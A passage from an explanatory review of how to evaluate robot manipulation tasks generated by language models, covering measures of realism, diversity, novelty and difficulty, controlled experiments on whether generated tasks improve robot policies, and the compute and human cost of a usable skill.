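To measure this, Yang and colleagues surveyed people about which changes make two tasks more different. The main action got the most votes, and they turned the ranking into a distance:

| What differs between the tasks | Votes, of 500 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Main action | 166 | 5 |
| Shape of the target location | 130 | 4 |
| Shape of the object | 112 | 3 |
| Colour of the object | 53 | 2 |
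| Colour of the target location | 39 | 1 |

Pushing a red block and pushing a blue block to the same place are 2 points apart, while pushing a bin and carrying it to the same place are 5 points apart.

Yang and colleagues grouped 100 proposed tasks by this distance, then plotted the same tasks by the embeddings of their descriptions. The groups overlapped in the plot, so descriptions that look similar to an embedding model may describe tasks that people consider different. The survey is also an imperfect standard, because it leaves out weight, precision and contact, which may matter more than colour in robot tasks.

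A task set that contains near-duplicates can still be useful for training. Policies trained on 10, 30 and 60 BBSEA tasks averaged 0%, 16% and 49% success on four unseen tasks. However, each training task came with 200 demonstrations, so the largest set also had six times as much data as the smallest.

### Realism and completion

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA in *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*. They used AI models to score how realistic the scenes were and whether the robot finished its tasks, measured diversity in two ways, and trained policies on the generated data.

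For realism, a vision-language model rates from 1 to 5 how well pictures of the scene match the task. In another version, one model describes the pictures and GPT-4 rates the description. Under the prompt, scenes also get credit for objects that one would expect to find nearby. For completion, a model uses eight video frames of the attempt to score it from 0 to 10.

To check these scores, 18 robotics researchers rated 20 tasks, ten from RoboGen and ten from GenSim. Two open models were useless as judges of task completion because LLaVA repeatedly gave exactly 8 out of 10 and Cambrian mostly gave 0. GPT-4V came closer to the researchers' ratings.

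Chen and colleagues describe their framework's results as highly consistent with human evaluations, but the published ratings show weaker agreement. On RoboGen's tasks, GPT-4V's scores correlate with the researchers' scores at about 0.55 for completion and only about 0.1 for realism. On GenSim's tasks, the correlation for realism is about 0.5. All these figures are rough because each set has only ten tasks.

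RoboGen scored well on completion but poorly on realism, because its objects often collided and ended up jumbled when the scene loaded. GenSim had the most realistic scenes by this measure but scored poorly on completion. Chen and colleagues attribute much of GenSim's low completion score to the judge's limited exposure to views from directly above. For colour-ordered insertion, the GenSim task with four L-shaped blocks, the researchers rated completion at 9.5 and GPT-4V rated it at 5.6. BBSEA did reasonably well on both measures.

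"Realism" here mostly means that the picture matches the description. A table with coloured blocks and zones can score well, although few real tables look like that. The score also does not measure whether the physics is realistic.

### Diversity of descriptions

Chen and colleagues' first measure of diversity uses only the task descriptions:

`diversity = −(1/N) · Σ_i log( (1/(N−1)) · Σ_(j≠i) e_i·e_j )`

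N is the number of tasks and e_i is the embedding of task i's description. The product e_i·e_j measures the similarity of two descriptions and equals 1 if they are identical. The formula averages each task's similarity to all the others, takes the logarithm of that average, averages the logarithms over all tasks and reverses the sign, so a higher score means more variety.

With one embedding model, MiniLM, GenSim scored 0.75 and BBSEA 1.28. To turn a score back into a typical similarity, raise e to the power of minus the score. This gives e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47 for GenSim and e^(−1.28) ≈ 0.28 for BBSEA, which seems a clear difference. But the result depends on the embedding model:

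| | MiniLM | MPNet | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| RoboGen | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| BBSEA | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

With Llama 3.1, the gap between GenSim and BBSEA narrows, with scores of 0.25 and 0.28, which correspond to typical similarities of 0.78 and 0.76. With Llama 3.2, GenSim ranks first.

BBSEA's drawer tasks suggest that MiniLM embeddings measure diversity more reliably than embeddings from the two Llama models. Many of the drawer task descriptions are almost the same sentence. With MiniLM, their diversity score is 0.37, far below the 1.22 for BBSEA's other tabletop tasks, but with both Llama models the drawer tasks score slightly higher than the others.

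Averaging also hides duplicates. Suppose ten tasks each have a similarity of 0.3 to one another, which gives a diversity of 1.20. If the set is expanded to 100 by including each task ten times, every task has nine exact copies and a similarity of 0.3 to the other 90. Its average similarity is (9 × 1 + 90 × 0.3) / 99 ≈ 0.36, so the set still scores 1.01, well above GenSim's 0.75. Measuring each task's similarity to its nearest neighbour would expose the copying, because every result would be 1.

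### Diversity of movement

The second measure uses recorded attempts at each task instead of the task descriptions. Chen and colleagues recorded 40 attempts per task and used 10, 20 or 40 of them to train a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. They then measured the model's error on all 40. If the recordings are all alike, training on ten should be enough to predict the rest.

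| Group of tasks | Error after 10 attempts | Error after 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GenSim, placing objects | 245.0 | 29.5 |
| GenSim, pushing piles | 68.3 | 14.5 |
| RoboGen, tabletop | 16.2 | 6.4 |
| RoboGen, on the ground | 45.8 | 14.5 |
| BBSEA, drawer | 402.4 | 69.6 |
| BBSEA, tabletop | 561.6 | 87.9 |

RoboGen's errors were low because every recording of a task began in the same state. Comparing descriptions could not have revealed this. The low error for GenSim's pile tasks also makes sense, since they all consist of pushing small objects into a zone.

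Comparisons between generators are less reliable. The systems differ in their actions, camera images and recording lengths, all of which can change the error. Chen and colleagues also kept BBSEA's failed attempts, so some of its high error may come from clumsy movements. The drawer tasks, which had nearly identical descriptions, look highly varied by this measure. The figures in the last column measure how well the model fits its training data, because it trained on every attempt in the test.

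Variety can also come from doing one task in different ways. According to *Towards Agentic Robots*, generating a solution does not necessarily generate a new task, so it helps to measure the two separately. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) does this by having an expert define a space of possible approaches to a task and measuring how much of that space the successful attempts cover.

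*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) proposes signature entropy, which measures the diversity of a set of robot demonstrations without a trained model. Within each task tested, sets with higher entropy produced more successful policies, with correlations of 0.74 to 1.00. This is better evidence of usefulness than most diversity measures have, but it applies to choosing demonstrations for a known task, not to choosing tasks.

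### A policy tested on varied versions

Finally, Chen and colleagues trained one policy per group of tasks to imitate the same recordings, and tested it on the same tasks with different layouts, object colours and starting positions. The GenSim policies scored 0.32 on placing objects, 0.20 on piles, 0.15 on stacking and 0.08 on assembly, while all the RoboGen and BBSEA policies scored 0.

GenSim had an advantage because its scores include partial credit and its recordings consist of a few high-level gripper poses, which are easier to imitate than long sequences of joint commands. The zeros for BBSEA are probably due more to the training data than to the tasks. Yang and colleagues' own policy averaged 69% on eight tasks with 200 successful demonstrations per task.

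The comparison used groups of only 11 to 49 tasks, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4V, so the ranking of the three generators may not hold with current models. Stronger models don't necessarily produce more variety, though. *Nav4Manip* (2026) shows scenes from its own generator next to scenes from GPT-6 Astra, and the GPT-6 Astra scenes have more repetitive layouts and appearances. That comparison covers only a few pictures, which Nav4Manip's developers selected.

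### Counting skills and objects

A simpler approach is to list the skills and objects a robot could use and count how many appear in the tasks. *RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks intended for real robots. Its lists contain 118 skills, 1,137 objects and eight settings, such as kitchens and laboratories.

RoboGene also uses these lists to increase variety. It counts how often each item has appeared, picks the least-used setting, and gives GPT-4o some of the least-used objects and skills that suit that setting. It uses three more prompts to check whether the robot could do the proposed task, whether the task is new enough, and whether it uses only the permitted items. A person then verifies the task, and the system stores lessons from failures for later proposals.

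Zhang and colleagues collected 900 tasks from each of several sources. They also pretrained a policy on 300 tasks from each source, with 15 demonstrations per task, and fine-tuned it on five new two-armed tasks. The last column shows how often it succeeded on a real robot when the objects, background, lighting or instructions changed, or when extra objects were present:

| Source of tasks | Repeated wording (BLEU-4) | Skills used | Objects used | Policy success |
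|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.6 | 18% | 36% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 25% | 31% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 25% | 22% | 17.8% |
| RoboGene | 1.8 | 92% | 63% | 40.2% |

BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences the task descriptions share, so a lower score means more varied descriptions. By that measure, GPT-4o's tasks were much more diverse than people's and almost as diverse as RoboGene's. But GPT-4o's tasks used barely more skills than people's, and the policy trained on them did slightly worse than the one trained on people's tasks. People seem to have reused their phrasing, which made their tasks look more alike than they were.

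Skill coverage matches the policy results better, but four sources are too few to establish a rule. RoboGene's tasks may have helped for other reasons too, such as having more steps. When conditions were unchanged, its lead over the human-designed tasks was smaller, 48% to 38%.

RoboGene's high coverage comes partly from its sampling rule, which favours whatever the counts show is missing. Without that rule, it used 50% of the skills. Coverage also treats a skill that appears once the same as one that appears 300 times, so it helps to report how common the most frequent skills are. Simple actions such as picking and placing made up more than 40% of the human-designed set, while no skill made up more than 5% of RoboGene's.

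### Novelty

Diversity describes a whole set of tasks, whereas novelty compares one task with those that already exist. The usual numerical measure of novelty is the distance from the new task to its nearest neighbour in a library, using embeddings of the description or the code. The result depends on the library, since a task can be missing from GenSim's ten original tasks but already exist in a larger benchmark.

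Alternatively, a language model can judge novelty, as in OMNI-EPIC, and reject proposals that add nothing interesting. RoboGene's novelty check is more specific and covers whether the objects are difficult (cloth or liquid, for example), how precise the contact must be, how many steps the task involves, and whether anything in the scene moves. These criteria could catch a task that only swaps one noun for another, but they mix novelty with difficulty.

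Nonsensical tasks can be novel too. Zhang and colleagues also tested a program that mechanically combined settings, objects and skills, producing tasks such as cooking a wrench. The program used 48% of the skills, nearly twice as many as GPT-4o, but people operating the robots remotely succeeded in only 48% of their attempts at its tasks, compared with 99% for RoboGene's.

Researchers should therefore compute diversity and novelty scores only for tasks that a robot can do. They should also compute them after any repairs, because repairs can make tasks more alike, for example by replacing awkward objects with easier ones. Wei and colleagues explicitly require their repair system to make tasks feasible without collapsing their diversity.

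### Difficulty

A varied set of tasks can still be too easy or too hard throughout. *RoboLab* estimates a task's difficulty from its definition, by adding the number of sub-tasks to a score from 0 to 3 for the hardest skill involved. Recognising an object scores 0, and turning one over scores 3. Tasks with a total of up to 2 are classed as simple, those with 3 or 4 as moderate, and those with 5 or more as complex.

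The policy π0.5 succeeded on 29.7% of attempts at simple tasks, 31.5% at moderate ones and 13.5% at complex ones. The formula identified the hardest group but did not separate simple tasks from moderate ones. For some weaker policies, success fell with each increase in complexity.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ManiLadder*, measure difficulty by training a standard policy on each task. Their benchmark has 112 hand-made tasks, from hanging up a mug to building a tent. The policy gets 20 demonstrations and a fixed amount of training, with a test of 50 attempts at regular intervals. Its best success rate sets the level:

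| Level | Success of the standard policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60–100% |
| 2 | 24–58% |
| 3 | 6–22% |
| 4 | 0–4% |

If a task missed its intended level, Gao and colleagues changed it, for example by varying the starting positions more, and retrained the policy. Each task took about four rounds on average, which suggests that even experienced designers are bad at guessing difficulty. A scripted expert can do every task, even those at level 4.

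Repeating the process with new demonstrations and training runs left 96% of tasks at the same level. Replacing the standard policy with π0.5 left 73% at the same level, and replacing it with GPT-6 Astra, which writes a control program for each task and may practise 20 times, left only 61%. GPT-6 Astra stacked six blocks every time, while neither trained policy succeeded more than 8% of the time. However, GPT-6 Astra did poorly on some tasks at lower levels, such as pushing a football.

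Difficulty therefore depends partly on the solver, although average success fell from level to level for all three solvers. The order also held on a real arm. On eight tasks, the real success rates were within 20 percentage points of the simulated ones, and most were much closer.

The same procedure would work for generated tasks that come with demonstrations. Training a policy on every task takes a lot of compute, but training on a random sample of a few dozen would show whether most of a generator's tasks are trivial or far too hard.

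### What to report together

Since each measure misses problems that another can catch, a useful report on a task generator would include several of them:

| Measure | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a completed run that matches the instruction | Impossible or nonsensical tasks that inflate the count |
| Ratings by people of a random sample of scenes | Colliding objects, and scenes that don't suit the task |
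| Similarity of each task to its nearest neighbour, with two embedding models | Copies and reworded repeats, and results that depend on the embedding |
| Number of skills and objects used, and the share of the most common ones | A set that is nearly all pick-and-place |
| Variety of starting states and movements within each task | Many recordings of what is really one attempt |
| Distance to a named library of existing tasks | Tasks that the robot could already practise elsewhere |
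| Success of one standard policy on a random sample of tasks | A set that is nearly all too easy or too hard |

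## Whether generated tasks lead to more robot skill

Even a varied set of feasible tasks may not be worth generating. Developers of task generators make two claims about the benefit, and each needs separate evidence.

The first claim is that automation produces more individual skills per hour of human work than building them by hand. To check this, a team would count the policies that pass a test the generator did not write and divide by all the hours people spent, including time repairing code, scanning objects, watching videos and supervising the real robot. It would then compare the result with the same figure for hand-built skills.

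The second claim is that training one policy on many generated tasks makes it better at tasks that were not generated. A hundred separate policies that each perform one task well would support only the first claim.

AnyTask comes close to testing the first claim, because its pipeline goes as far as running trained policies on a real arm. Gong and colleagues report how long the GPUs ran, but not how many hours people spent. AgenticTask saved 167 tasks per hour over about four days, including pauses and restarts, but *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* lists gains from training policies on these tasks as still to be tested. The first claim is plausible, since language models now write code that engineers used to write, but these figures don't show how much human time that saves.

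### A controlled test of the second claim

Suppose a laboratory trains three policies on 30,000 demonstrations each. The first policy gets 50 generated tasks with 600 demonstrations per task, the second gets 300 tasks with 100, and the third gets 3,000 tasks with 10. The model, number of training steps and recording method are the same for all three. If the second policy does better than the first on new tasks, the greater variety of tasks is the likely reason, because both had the same amount of data. The third might do worse than the second if ten demonstrations are too few to learn a task from.

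The laboratory would then repeat the experiment with tasks written by people. If the results are about equal, the generator's advantage is that its tasks cost less.

The test tasks have to come from a source other than the generator, such as a benchmark that another group wrote by hand. Tasks held back from the generator's output share objects, phrasing and common actions with the training tasks, so a policy can do well on them without having learned anything more general. Each condition also needs several training runs.

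### The closest experiments

None of the following experiments meets all these conditions, but several meet some of them.

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tasks. The benchmark has 365 kitchen tasks, and a language model helped design the 300 that involve several steps. The model listed 60 activities, such as brewing coffee, and proposed tasks for each, with the objects and skills involved. People wrote the code and recorded the demonstrations by remote control. The earlier *RoboCasa* (2024) had used a language model to suggest tasks in the same way.

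They pretrained GR00T N1.5, a policy built on a vision-language model, on 50 or 300 of these tasks. They then fine-tuned it on tasks that were not in the pretraining data. The table shows average success on 16 such tasks, all with several steps:

| Pretraining data | 50 demonstrations per new task | 500 demonstrations per new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 33.3% |
| 50 tasks | 23.8% | 38.5% |
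| 300 tasks | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| 300 tasks plus synthetic demonstrations | 22.7% | 42.1% |

A policy pretrained on 300 tasks learned each new task from 50 demonstrations about as well as a policy without pretraining did from 500. This is good evidence that a robot needs fewer demonstrations to learn a new task after practicing many others.

This comparison is weaker evidence that the number of tasks caused the difference. Each pretraining task came with 100 demonstrations, so the larger set apparently also had six times as much data. Each figure rests on 480 test attempts. Chance variation in those attempts would not explain the 8.5-point gap in the first column, but it could explain the 5.5-point gap in the second. The 16 test tasks came from the same process as the training tasks, although they belonged to different activities. Without fine-tuning, the best policy succeeded at them only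 4.4% of the time.

The last row of the table shows that adding more synthetic demonstrations can make the results worse. MimicGen, a program that adapts human recordings to new scenes, generated 10,000 for each of 60 single-skill tasks. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the worse results to the uneven quality of these demonstrations. The synthetic demonstrations also made up about 80% of the total hours, so the policy may have trained less on tasks with several steps.

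RoboGene compared generated tasks with human-written ones, which RoboCasa365 did not do. With equal numbers of tasks and demonstrations, pretraining on RoboGene's tasks worked better than pretraining on human-written tasks, but pretraining on tasks from GPT-4o did not. Generated tasks can therefore be better than human-written ones, depending on the generator. The experiment did not vary the number of tasks.

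Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested policies outside the generator that had produced their training data, though with new scenes instead of new tasks. Their agent furnishes rooms for a given task and runs the physics after every change to see whether anything falls over. In the harder of two tasks, a robot on wheels had to carry a drink can from one table to another. For comparison, Xia and colleagues built two simplified generators modelled on earlier systems and gave each the same number of scenes and demonstrations:

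| Policy trained on | Success in SAGE's scenes | Success in the first simplified generator's scenes | Success in the second's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE's scenes | 46.0% | 39.1% | 24.7% |
| First simplified generator's scenes | 14.4% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Second simplified generator's scenes | 13.1% | 13.5% | 16.2% |

SAGE's policy did best even in the other generators' scenes, so its advantage did not come only from being tested in rooms like those it was trained on. Success also rose as Xia and colleagues added scenes, but they added demonstrations at the same time. All the tests took place in simulation.

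RoboTwin 2.0 and GenManip offer less direct evidence. In RoboTwin 2.0, a language model writes code that carries out two-armed tasks and revises it after simulated trials. Gong and colleagues point out that its transfer to real robots relies on policies pretrained with real-robot data, so the generated data can't be the only cause of that transfer. GenManip turns a task description into a graph of objects, relations and goals, and uses demonstrations to confirm that a robot can do the task, but this doesn't test whether generated tasks lead to more robot skill.

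### Large simulated datasets

One of the strongest results from simulation alone depended little on language models. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot, a policy trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real-robot recordings, although it started from a vision-language model pretrained on images and text. In 120 real pick-and-place attempts across four rooms, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time. The policy π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-robot data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

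The paper attributes MolmoBot's advantage over π0.5 to the simulated training data. Its evidence includes a second policy with the same architecture as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, which did much better than π0 after training on that data. But this policy reached only 46.5%, so much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 probably comes from its newer model and training method.

People defined all six types of task: picking up an object, placing it in a container, placing it next to something, placing it in a container of a given colour, opening furniture and opening doors. Programs then chose among more than 94,000 indoor environments and thousands of objects, and varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. Scripted planners produced the movements. The language model wrote object descriptions of one to five words for the instructions, which also used ordinary category names.

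So hand-written procedures produced nearly all the variety that MolmoBot's pipeline added. The result is strong evidence for large-scale simulation, but provides little evidence on whether language models should invent the tasks. The result also covers a narrow range of skills. A version trained to open doors opened a real one in only two of nine attempts, though hardware faults interfered.

*Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a much larger role. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra reconstructs a real scene from images or video, then creates variations with different objects, layouts and backgrounds. To measure the value of variety, Gu and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations at 1,000 and raised the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000. Success at stacking cups in 100 unseen scenes rose steadily. Fixing the number of demonstrations is the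 right way to separate the effect of variety from that of volume, but the experiment covers only one task, and the extra worlds are versions of it.

*MolmoB0T* also reports an experiment with a fixed number of demonstrations (50,000), in which adding environments had little effect on picking objects up. The two results may be compatible. MolmoBot's environments have several rooms each, so even its smallest set contained many backgrounds, while Gu and colleagues started from ten worlds and varied the objects as well. Nasiriany and colleagues found a similar levelling off. Success in new kitchens rose from 29.6% to 39.6% when the number of training kitchens went from 5 to 25, but only to 44.7% with 2,500.

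Gu and colleagues trained policies on 60 real demonstrations per task, then refined them in simulation. Average success on a real robot across five precise tasks, such as inserting a gear, rose from 53% to 91%, compared with 85% when the policies were refined on the real robot instead. The simulations were faithful copies of the real scenes without the variations, so the result is better evidence for the value of accurate simulation than for that of varied simulation.

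### What precision costs

More tasks may not help a robot that lacks the precision for a particular one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation on three tasks, including inserting a square peg into a hole. They found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate follows

`log N = m / (P − c) + n`

P is the tolerance the task allows, such as the gap between the peg and the hole. The limit c is the tightest tolerance the system can approach, however much data it has, and m and n are fitted constants. As P approaches c, the required data grows without bound.

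For 50% success at peg insertion, m is 8.59 and c is 2.35 millimetres. Narrowing the gap from 10 millimetres to 5 multiplies the required demonstrations by `exp(8.59/2.65 − 8.59/7.65)`, or about eight. Narrowing it from 5 millimetres to 4 multiplies them by another seven according to the formula, but by only about two according to the study's separate fits of success against data. The formula is therefore less certain for gaps close to the 2.35-millimetre limit.

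The limit depends on the whole system:

| Setup for peg insertion | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| Demonstrations that insert the peg directly | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation in the objects and their positions | 1.00 mm |

The standard demonstrations came from a cautious script that paused to realign the peg and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5-millimetre gap. The direct script succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts were easier to imitate. A solver that often fails can therefore produce good training data if the generator keeps only the successes. The last row shows a drawback of variety, since a policy that must handle more shapes and positions needs more data to reach the same precision.

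### The dispute over scaling

Supporters of scaling can point to cheap model calls, improving coding models and simulators that can run many attempts in parallel. AgenticTask made only 0.12 model calls per saved task when it simply retried failed configurations. If three quarters of the generated tasks fail, a laboratory can compensate by generating four times as many.

A sceptic can object that the surviving tasks are not a random sample, because a filter that requires a completed run keeps tasks the solver can already do, which tend to be short. In AgenticTask's inspection, completion rates were 23% for single-skill tasks and 0.4% for multi-skill ones. If these rates are typical and both kinds take the average 22 seconds to generate, producing one task with a completed run takes about a minute and a half of generation for single-skill tasks and about an hour and a half for multi-skill ones.

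The best reply is that a better solver can solve many of those tasks later, and practice can improve the solver. Gu and colleagues gave their agent a growing library of written procedures from other tasks, then had it write control programs for 20 long tasks. Its success rate rose from 52.9% with no library to 82.2% with 136 procedures. This is also evidence for a version of the second claim, because experience on some tasks helped with others, though through written procedures rather than through training a single policy.

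Language models also tend to repeat ideas, so the thousandth task may add little to the first hundred. RoboGene and similar systems counter this by sampling skills that have rarely appeared more often, but they can sample only skills already on their lists.

Missing physics is harder to fix by generating more data. MolmoBot is limited to rigid and jointed objects because soft materials and complicated contact could not be simulated accurately enough. A million demonstrations with the wrong friction may teach a robot the wrong grip. Gu and colleagues calibrate the simulator against video of real objects. Their agent estimated friction, bounciness and pendulum length with an average error of 4.2%, compared with 25.0% for typical values supplied by a language model. But calibration requires recordings of the real objects, so each new material requires some of the real-world work that simulation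 was supposed to avoid.

### The cost of a usable skill

A fair account charges every failure to the skills that work:

`cost per usable skill = (generating + solving + training + checking) / policies that pass an independent test`

No source here reports all of these costs for one system, but several report parts of them:

| Step | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building a simulated lemon-cutting scene | 13.9 million tokens, down from 28.1 million without procedures from related tasks | Gu and colleagues |
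| Recording demonstrations with a planner | 1 to 2 cents each | *MolmoB0T* |
| Recording 100 human demonstrations of one task | About 80 minutes of recorded time | Nasiriany and colleagues |
| Training a reinforcement learning skill for one object | About 20 minutes on an L4 GPU | Gong and colleagues |
| Training one policy for a precise task | About 20 hours on an A100 GPU | Xu and colleagues |
| Training one policy on 300 tasks | 48 hours on a GH200 GPU | Nasiriany and colleagues |

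Simulated demonstrations have become very cheap. At the reported price, MolmoBot's 1.7 million demonstrations cost about $17,000 to $34,000 in computing. Writing task code also costs little, although a detailed reconstruction, such as the lemon-cutting scene, can still take a lot of model time.

For many single skills, training a policy now takes more compute than recording demonstrations. At AnyTask's reported speed, recording 1,000 demonstrations takes a little over an hour on an L4, a modest GPU. Training a policy on image data took Xu and colleagues about 20 hours on a much more powerful GPU. Searching for a reward function adds more training, since Eureka could try 400 reward functions for a single task.

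Training one policy on all the tasks spreads the training effort over many skills, but learning new tasks can make the policy worse at old ones. Nasiriany and colleagues trained a policy on 65 simple tasks, and it succeeded at them 41.5% of the time. After further training on 20 longer tasks alone, its success rate on the simple tasks fell to 13.9%. If a generator keeps producing new tasks, the policy therefore also needs continued training on the old ones.

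Checking has become faster in simulation but still takes people's time on a real robot. GenSim's reviewers needed seconds per video, while Gong and colleagues ran 30 real attempts per policy. If each attempt takes a minute, including putting the objects back, a policy needs half an hour of supervision, and 1,000 separate skills would need 500 hours.
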